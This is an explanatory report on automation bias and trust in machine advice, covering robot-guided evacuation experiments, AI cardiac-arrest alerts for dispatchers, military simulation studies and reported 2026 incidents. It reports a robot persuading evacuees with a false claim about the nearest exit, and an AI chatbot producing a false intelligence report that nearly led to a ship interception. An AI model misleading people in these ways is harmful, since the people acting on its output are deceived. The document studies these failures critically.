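Graded warnings are useful when they lead someone to do different things at different levels. Suppose a family can reach a shelter in a minute, and so should go at any chance above 5%. They should act on every level of a graded warning, so an on/off warning with a low threshold would serve them just as well. A hospital that has to move fragile patients might need a chance of at least 25%. Only 16% of on/off warnings at the low threshold would be true, so the hospital would have no reason to act on any of them. With graded warnings, it could act on the highest level and prepare at the others.

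Experiments on whether it helps for a system to show how certain it is have had mixed results. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms did better than on/off alarms, presumably because people could better estimate the chance of a real problem. They also cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an automated aid to judge whether images contained more blue or orange dots. Reporting the aid's certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage did not help people use its advice better.

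People may also treat a low grade as "no danger". Tatasciore and colleagues describe a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many said they always rejected its advice when confidence was low, even though that advice was sometimes right. If everyone ignored the middle and lowest grades of tornado warning, 40 of the 90 tornadoes with a warning would catch people unprepared.

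Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The advice was right 75% of the time. For about half of the students, the advice was labelled to show whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Those students rejected wrong advice more often when the label was "somewhat", but they also rejected correct advice more often, and overall the labels did not improve their decisions.

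These results suggest that a graded alarm works best when people can do something useful at the middle level, such as checking a gauge or moving closer to a shelter. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) makes a related proposal that officials could present volcano alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. It argues that people lose faith in alerts most when they see them as predictions that keep failing. It did not test how people near a volcano would respond to alerts presented this way.

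## Why did people follow a faulty robot in a staged fire?

A fire alarm warns people but doesn't show them where to go, and evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in. If everyone heads for the same door, the crush can kill people. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. Robots stationed in a building could direct people to other exits, but only if people follow them. Georgia Tech researchers set out to test whether people would, and came to worry that people follow robots too readily.

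### The staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for 26 people, who received $10 for taking part and did not know there would be an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers told participants that the study was testing reading comprehension and the robot's ability to guide people to a room.

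The robot had wheels, two arms for pointing and a sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot". A hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 people straight to a meeting room, but took the other 13 into the wrong room first and circled there twice.

Participants then read an article with the door closed while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up and pointing towards a back exit they had never used. They could also leave by the front door they had come in through, which had an exit sign.

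All 26 people counted in the results followed the robot. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that two others never left the room and the researchers excluded two more. If the two who stayed are included, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

The back exit was real, so following the robot was not a mistake in the usual sense. The researchers called it overtrust because half of the participants had just seen the robot get lost. Those participants' reliance was well calibrated only if the robot was still more likely than they were to pick a safe way out.

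### More serious failures

The researchers then tested worse failures with 16 more people. Five had a broken robot, five had a robot that could not move, and six had a robot that gave wrong directions during the fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that, for several participants, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The robot that gave wrong directions pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture.

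In an interview for WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, two stood beside it, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was going on. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the 16 people in the later tests must have included 11 who followed it and all five who didn't.

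The researchers found that only errors the robot made during the emergency itself discouraged people from following it. Even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had come in. But only six people took part in that test, too few to show how common this behaviour would be.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes what participants said afterwards. Most remembered the robot's earlier mistake. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that people inferred this trust from having just followed it.

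### Why simulations gave a different answer

The same team had found in online simulations that a robot's mistakes did make people less willing to follow it. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. In one version, they could lose a $1 bonus by being slow, and in the other, they had to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out in time.

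| Robot's performance in the first maze | Chose it again, bonus version | Chose it again, emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the exit | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Took a long detour or never reached the exit | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

In the bonus version, 42 people chose a robot again after it had failed, but only 22 of them said they trusted it. Others were curious or thought a poor guide was better than none. Following a robot is therefore weak evidence that a person trusts it.

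People whose robot failed in the emergency maze had seen it fail at finding an exit, the same job they would next rely on it to do. In the staged fire, the robot had only taken a poor route to a meeting room. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the team also ran an office simulation in which the robot's mistake was a detour to a meeting room. There too, according to Wagner and colleagues, far fewer people followed the robot in the emergency that came next.

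The office simulation and the staged fire also differed in other ways. In the simulation, the robot asked people whether they wanted guidance, which may have prompted them to think about its record, whereas in the real hallway it just pointed. A robot in the same room may also have more influence than one on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people obeyed a robot's instruction to throw books in the trash when it was in the room, but not when it appeared by video. The staged fire also had real smoke, a loud alarm and experimenters nearby. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

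Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast with the emergency maze. If half of people abandoned a robot after a detour, the probability that all 13 would follow it is about 1 in 8,000. But the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. If a detour made 15% of people refuse, all 13 would still follow about 12% of the time. With 13 out of 13 following, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would follow runs from 75% to 100%. The experiment therefore shows that most people in this setting will follow a robot that has just got lost, although the mistake may have made some people less willing to do so.

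### When a crowd runs the other way

Each person in the staged fire was alone with the robot. Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested what happens when other people go the other way. In their online simulation, 480 people followed a robot to a meeting room and then had 40 seconds to escape. The robot either led the way to an exit or stood still and pointed to another robot further along the route. For half of the participants, a crowd of animated figures ran in the opposite direction. The two exits were equally far away, and neither was visible at first.

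| Robot's behaviour | Followed it, no crowd | Followed it, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads, after a detour | 60% | 12% |
| Points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points, after a detour | 19% | 3% |

The detour made much more difference when people could follow a crowd instead of the robot. It cut the share of people who followed a leading robot by 33 percentage points with a crowd and by 15 points without one, though the smaller drop could be due to chance with about 60 people per group. A person alone with a robot that has made a mistake may follow it for lack of a better idea.

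*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites a physical test by Boukas and colleagues in which a robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow its guidance. It is therefore not a general rule that nearly everyone follows a robot in a real building.

Wagner's own group again found that people follow guide robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. About 95% followed the robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. The procedure in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) includes no staged mistake, so this result supports the finding that people follow guide robots, but not that they overlook the robots' errors.

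The 2023 experiment also compared a single robot with a team of robots. Since 95% of people followed overall, both arrangements must have worked far better than the pointing robots in the simulation, which only 27% of people followed even when there was no crowd and the robots had made no mistake. People seem to follow robots more in a building than on a screen, whether or not the robot has made a mistake. This may be a bigger reason people followed the faulty robot in the staged fire than any special willingness to forgive mistakes.

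### What happens when the robot gives a reason

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) returned to one case from the crowd simulation, in which a robot that had taken a detour tried to lead people away from a crowd. The robot showed each of 240 new participants one of four messages. The figure for no message comes from the earlier study.

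| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last two messages did significantly better than no message. The first two may have helped a little, but the differences could be due to chance. In a second experiment, a much longer explanation persuaded no more people than the short claim about the closest exit and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

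The most persuasive message was untrue, because the two exits were equally far away, and participants had no way to check it in time. An explanation can make people more likely to follow a robot without helping them judge whether they should.

### Five possible explanations

The researchers called the result overtrust. Wagner said in the Georgia Tech statement that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". Participants' statements that they trusted the robot are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence if participants inferred their trust from their own behaviour.

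A second possibility is that people deferred to the robot as an authority. Its sign and lights made it look official, and some participants said they followed it because of the sign. The message experiment provides only a hint of support, since calling the robot an "emergency robot" attracted 32% of people, compared with 25% for "a robot", and the difference was not statistically significant.

Participants may also have believed they were safe. Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who thinks the smoke is fake takes no risk by following the robot, and may do so out of politeness or because the experiment seems to require it. Robinette, Li and colleagues acknowledged these possibilities. But people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic.

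People can also defer to robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They may have considered a bomb very unlikely, but they can't have been trying to please an experimenter.

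Following the robot may have been reasonable. An emergency robot might have information from a building's fire sensors, while a person at the meeting room door can see only smoke. Suppose someone thinks that one robot in ten is faulty, and that 80% of faulty robots and 10% of working ones would take a detour. After seeing a detour, they should think this robot is 47% likely to be faulty. If working robots choose a safe exit 95% of the time and faulty ones 50%, the robot's directions are still 74% likely to be safe. Following it makes sense if the person thinks the front door is less than 74% likely to be safe.

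This account fits the finding that the robot's errors during the fire mattered more than its errors before it, because errors during a fire are better evidence of whether its directions are reliable in one. It does not explain why anyone headed for a dark room blocked by furniture.

Finally, people may not have considered any alternative. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline could have narrowed participants' attention to the most obvious route. They add that if people did not realise they had a choice, following the robot may not have involved trust at all. But there was no countdown in the hallway, and people who felt safe had little reason to be full of adrenaline. It is more plausible that participants looked no further than the robot because it was the most noticeable thing in the hallway.

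A combination of the last few explanations fits the evidence better than a strong belief that robots are infallible. Participants felt little danger, and they had one conspicuous instruction and some reason to think it was sound.

A better experiment would repeat the staged fire with and without the detour, and change one feature at a time:

| Change | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Replace the robot with a lit arrow pointing the same way | Overtrust of robots in particular |
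| Remove the robot's emergency sign and lights | Deference to authority |
| Use a building whose occupants don't know about the study | Belief that the experiment was safe |
| Let people see that the way to the front door is free of smoke | Reasonable inference |
| Point out the front exit just before the alarm | Failure to consider alternatives |

If an explanation is right, fewer people should follow the robot when the matching change is made. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% would take about 75 people per group, or 450 people for the five changes and an unchanged version, before adding the detour. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a system that Wagner's group was building because physical tests are difficult. Virtual reality could make the danger more vivid, but it would remove the physical robot, whose presence may be one of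 the main reasons people followed.

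## Do trained professionals use advice better in real emergencies?

Unlike the people in the staged fire, who had never practised with a guide robot, dispatchers, paramedics and military officers train for emergencies, often with the systems they will use. Even so, trained dispatchers in a large field trial made little use of advice that could have helped them. Accounts of American military operations in 2026 describe people trusting bad advice too readily, but those accounts rest mostly on anonymous sources.

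### Alerts for cardiac arrest

Dispatchers fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first emergency call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 16-month randomised trial of whether software could help. The trial took place at Copenhagen's emergency call centre, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training for the job.

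The software analyzed call audio and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers were free to ignore it. If they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned confirmed cardiac arrests.

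| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly classified | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| "Arrest" judgments that were true | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. But more than four in five of its alerts were false, because only 0.7% of calls involved a cardiac arrest.

Whenever the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, random assignment determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered 654 of these calls, all confirmed cardiac arrests.

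| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Based on the published counts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in recognition runs from about 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little.

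### Why the software's advantage did not carry over

The alerts could help less than the software's overall accuracy suggests. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point gain, based on an earlier comparison between the software and dispatchers. But dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect use of the alerts could not have produced a gain that large.

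The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, and these seem to have been easier for dispatchers to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The two groups of calls differ slightly in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same arrests. This is another example of the shared evidence problem, since both relied on the same caller.

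The alerts failed to save time even though, on average, they appeared about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. When the software hid its alert, the gap was 22 seconds. Dispatchers who saw the alert therefore seem to have kept listening until what they heard convinced them, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that these dispatchers had not complied with the alert.

If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses unnecessarily, raising the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised, without counting the benefit of recognising other arrests sooner. There were 4,283 false alerts in total, but dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of those calls.

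If a city has idle ambulances, 28 wasted journeys may be worth a better chance of saving a life, but if all its ambulances are busy, a wasted journey may delay help for someone else. Dispatchers could also have used an alert as a prompt to ask again about the patient's breathing. That would take a few seconds, and it is a better response than obeying or ignoring an alert that is right less than a fifth of the time.

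The trial provides little evidence on whether dispatchers would come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest. Server problems kept the software from processing about a quarter of calls, and randomization withheld about half of the remaining alerts, so dispatchers had little reason to feel reassured when no alert appeared. In ordinary use, the software would give no alert in 15% of cardiac arrests, so relying on the absence of an alert could be dangerous.

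Dispatchers also handled both calls with visible alerts and calls with hidden ones, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and used that knowledge when an alert was hidden. That would make the alerts look less useful than they were. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that they should have taught dispatchers more about the software. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert had nothing on the screen to check it against.

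Better recognition would not have solved the whole problem. With alerts, dispatchers recognised 93% of the arrests but began instructions for chest compressions in only 65%. In about 5% of those calls, the caller could not reach the patient. An alert that only helps dispatchers recognise an arrest may do little about whatever else kept them from starting instructions.

Blomberg and colleagues compare their result with a trial that found no evidence that software interpreting fetal heart rates during labour reduced poor outcomes. They also cite a review in which clinicians described decision aids as useful but seldom used them.

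### What ambulance crews fear about AI

Paramedics may have reasons for caution that an accuracy score does not measure. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States for *From 911 to Hospital*, asking about the technology they use and the AI they might use in future. The clinicians' concerns included unreliable equipment, software that misses the context of a case, legal and privacy problems, interruptions to their work and loss of professional autonomy.

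The researchers organise these concerns around situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Members of an emergency team must share some of this awareness. Dispatchers, paramedics, firefighters and hospital staff each see part of the situation and pass on what they know, often by radio and in a hurry.

If a dispatcher accepts a software alert and tells the crew to expect a cardiac arrest, the crew may take this as her judgment, or even as a fact from the caller, and plan around it. The software has then influenced people who never saw its advice and don't know how often it is wrong. The crew can better decide what to bring and what to check if she says, "The software flagged a possible arrest, but the caller says the patient is talking."

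Hou and colleagues also describe research on the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who monitor an automated system are slower to detect failures than people who do the task themselves. If AI monitored a patient's vital signs, a paramedic might pay less attention to small changes in them. The dispatch software largely avoided this risk because dispatchers still had to conduct the whole call.

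Interviews can show why clinicians might reject a tool, but not how often they would reject it or whether they would be right to. Many of the clinicians' comments were about AI they had only imagined using. The dispatch trial is better evidence of behaviour, and the interviews suggest some explanations for that behaviour that the trial did not test.

### Simulated strikes and unfamiliar aircraft

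Military researchers cannot randomly give commanders bad advice about real targets, so experiments use simulations and mostly civilian participants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to tell enemies from civilians in aerial images shown only briefly. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

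In both of the study's experiments, participants reversed their judgment in most cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially as a result. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and gives in to 60% of random objections. On the images where the robot objects, she will keep a right answer 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4) and correct a wrong one 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). Her final accuracy on those images will be 46%, slightly below the 50% she would get by guessing.

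A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. That counts against the idea that everyone in the main staged-fire experiment followed the robot because it was physically present, although the tasks were very different. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

The participants had to rely on memory because the images had disappeared, so an objection from a competent adviser would have been a good reason to reconsider. They failed to detect that the robot's objections carried no information, and the task gave them little opportunity to find out. A trained image analyst who could look at the picture again might do better, but the study did not test this.

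Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, examined whether knowing more about AI changes how people rely on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a simulated national security task, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most knowledge.

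One interpretation is that people who know a little about AI have learned what it can do but not yet where it fails. But the experiment compared different people, so it does not show that an introductory course would make someone rely on AI too much. Knowledge of AI is also different from knowledge of aircraft. An experienced pilot might know little about AI and still reject a wrong identification because she recognises the shape of the wing.

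### A Chinese ship and a false report

In September 2026, CNN broke the story that the American military had almost intercepted a Chinese ship that spring because of a false intelligence report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises it in detail. CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon and the command involved did not respond to its requests for comment.

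According to CNN, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying.

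The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report in the standard format. The report circulated within the military, which was at war with Iran and began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but officials called off the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake.

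The accounts differ slightly about who misidentified the cargo. Schuler writes that the chatbot did, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst. Both could be true if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but the public accounts do not establish what checks the analyst made.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer might be suspicious of an answer read directly from a chatbot, but once the answer was in a standard report, it looked like the work of trained analysts. The officers who began planning the operation may not have known they were relying on AI, so even thorough training on the weaknesses of chatbots might not have helped them.

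It also would not have helped if more officers had read the report and agreed with it, because they would all have been relying on the same mistake. Checking the evidence behind the report did work.

The conclusion also deserved suspicion because such cargo is presumably very rare. As with the fire detector, most warnings of a rare danger are false, even when the system is good.

Under the earlier rule for when to look first, checking the report would have been worthwhile even if it had been as likely to be right as wrong, as long as the delay added less harm than boarding the ship. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake could be extremely harmful. A cargo ship is slow enough to follow while analysts reread the intelligence, so the officers were under less time pressure than a dispatcher with a dying patient on the line. The aircraft may have made the decision feel more urgent than it was, although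 none of CNN's sources is on record about that.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A September account in Bloomberg put the toll at more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

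Reports based on the military's early findings attribute the strike to the United States. CNN's sources said the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated within a week that the United States was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a similar New York Times report of 11 March on the preliminary findings of a military investigation. President Trump acknowledged in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but doubted that a conclusive report would ever be possible.

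Accounts also broadly agree that the military was using old information about the site. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an Associated Press assessment of satellite images and maps found that the school was once part of a neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and was later fenced off and converted. The American target database still listed the building as a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how the error may have gone uncorrected. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated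 replacement is years behind schedule.

If this account is right, the military had for years held information that could have prevented the strike. Even with better judgment, the person who approved the target might not have found it in the time available, but checking a recent satellite image might have shown that the building was a school, as it had been for years.

Commanders may also have had an explicit warning. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, says the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets contained alerts that repeatedly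 called for officials to re-verify old intelligence.

This would make Minab partly a case of underreliance, because people overrode a correct warning from a machine. The warnings were about the age of the intelligence, not the presence of a school. If a large share of the targets had them, they would have done little to set this building apart, and commanders may have grown used to dismissing them. That is speculation, since no public account gives the number of warnings or how many were justified. But an old file is a good reason to check again before destroying a building, even if most old files are accurate.

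### What part did AI play at Minab?

The Maven Smart System is software that helps the American military analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. It worked with Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder reports that the combined system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, instead reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled the military to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Neither figure shows whether the software suggested the school as a target.

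The reported explanations have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more likely. The newspaper also reported that Claude helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), when reporters asked that month whether AI had a role, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Central Command declined to comment.

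In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry who attributed a larger role in the strike to AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays their list of contributing factors: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the list, in which AI is only one of several causes.

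AI could have contributed in different ways, and the evidence does not settle which of these accounts is right:

- The software may have proposed the building, or presented it as a valid target, and people may have accepted this without checking. That would be automation bias in the strict sense. It fits Bloomberg's account, but no public document shows what the software displayed about this site.
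- The software may have helped to produce targets faster than people could check them. This fits the reported rush and would be true even if every officer distrusted the software.
- The building may have reached the strike list through the old database alone. In that case, the strike might have happened without any AI, as the officials quoted in March seemed to believe.

The evidence that the database entry was outdated is stronger than the evidence that AI played any particular role. Several news organisations reported the outdated entry, and the site's history supports it. But many articles repeat the same few Bloomberg and CNN reports, and some of the anonymous sources may be drawing on the same inquiry, so ten articles that agree may contain only one or two independent pieces of evidence.

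If a careful check of one target took an analyst an hour, checking 1,000 targets in a day would require about 42 analysts working around the clock. This is not an estimate of what happened, because the military could have checked many targets before the war began. But software that proposes targets in seconds does not shorten the time a person needs to find a recent image and study it, so a staff large enough to check 50 proposals properly could not check 1,000 in the same time.

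The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military hit over 3,000 targets in the first days and had underfunded human review. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting.

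Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the programme that produced Maven, told the newspaper that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to hire. If he is right, the officers who used the new software may have had fewer experienced colleagues to question its output and catch errors.

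### The unpublished inquiry

After a notable strike, the military usually carries out a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. An American official told CNN that a separate internal inquiry was meant to replace it and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have run together.

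The officer in charge of the inquiry submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Hegseth had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

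Secrecy may have affected later decisions as well as what the public knew. CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. An officer who approved a bad target and never learned of the mistake would have no reason to treat the next target differently.

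Few details have emerged about changes to procedure. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that the military should connect its databases and use more AI. Software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to check. The Decoder describes a new Pentagon programme for AI agents as a move in this direction, but does not report that it has prevented any mistakes.

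An automatic comparison of this kind could be useful because a public map does not share the errors of a military database, but its value would depend on what happened after it found a mismatch. If commanders really did bypass the existing warnings, another warning they could bypass might not have saved the school. This does not show whether a fixed rule would work better.

### What expertise protects against

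Expertise seems to help most when professionals have rehearsed what to do and can see or hear the evidence directly. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. A stressed paramedic might therefore still be able to give the right drug but be less able to notice that a monitor's reading contradicts the patient's appearance, or to tell the hospital about it.

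They also describe research in which experts understood a situation faster and more accurately than novices because they had seen many similar ones. Having better evidence of their own helps protect experts against bad advice, but it can also make good advice seem unnecessary, which may be part of what happened in Copenhagen. The radiologists in the knee study had the same difficulty when they overrode an AI that was right more often than they were.

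The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship had no such evidence. They could not see the cargo, and the report's format gave them no reason to doubt it. The two cases suggest that professionals rely too little on a machine when they have their own evidence, and too much when they receive its conclusions through a trusted channel. This is only a hypothesis, and in earlier experiments wrong advice misled some pathologists and dermatology professionals who could see the images for themselves.

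Skilled professionals may also fail to ask the right question about a correct output. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid in Syria in 2019 during which the Maven software detected a vehicle that military personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, it killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, a claim the military rejected. The software may have correctly detected a vehicle, but this did not show who was inside.

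Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians, but this does not show that it increased harm. The number of deaths also depends on how many strikes a military carries out, where it strikes and what it is willing to risk, all of which can change at the same time as the software.

Incidents like these show how a failure can happen, but not how often. If the school was the only mistaken target among 1,000 on the first day, the error rate would be 0.1%, but 20 other unreported mistakes would raise it to 2.1%. Even if we knew the true rate, we would need a comparable rate for targets that people chose and checked without AI to tell whether AI had made errors more or less common. The public knows about the Chinese ship only because four people spoke to CNN, and nobody outside the military can say how many other AI-written reports were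 false, or how many were correct and useful.

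## Which displays help a hurried user accept good advice and reject bad advice?

The Copenhagen dispatchers saw an alert without any reasons or confidence estimate. Designers have tried adding both. They have also tried describing a problem without recommending a response, and making people think before they see any advice.

Any of these designs can change how people respond to good advice, bad advice or both, so whether a display helps can depend on how often the machine is right. Suppose a new display makes people accept 5 percentage points more of the good advice but 20 points more of the bad. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the display adds 4.5 correct decisions and 2 mistakes per 100 decisions, so it helps. If the machine is right 70% of the time, it adds 3.5 correct decisions and 6 mistakes, so it does harm.

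### Showing how confident the machine is

Pilots can't always see ice on their own aircraft, since it can form on the tail. Yet 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots in a survey described in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) relied mainly on visual checks. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for different responses, and the wrong one can make things worse. The researchers were designing a system that would detect ice from its effect on how the aircraft flew.

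McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display for a decision aid. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the session. Pilots who saw the current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

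Tatasciore and colleagues found no such benefit in their 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, where they labelled advice "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had told students that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the advice was right exactly that often.

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that was right | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Good advice accepted | 91% | 87% | 88% |
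| Bad advice rejected | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 11.3 seconds |

The effects of the two labels roughly cancelled out. Across all missions, students with labels accepted 89% of good advice and rejected 72% of bad advice, almost the same rates as students without labels.

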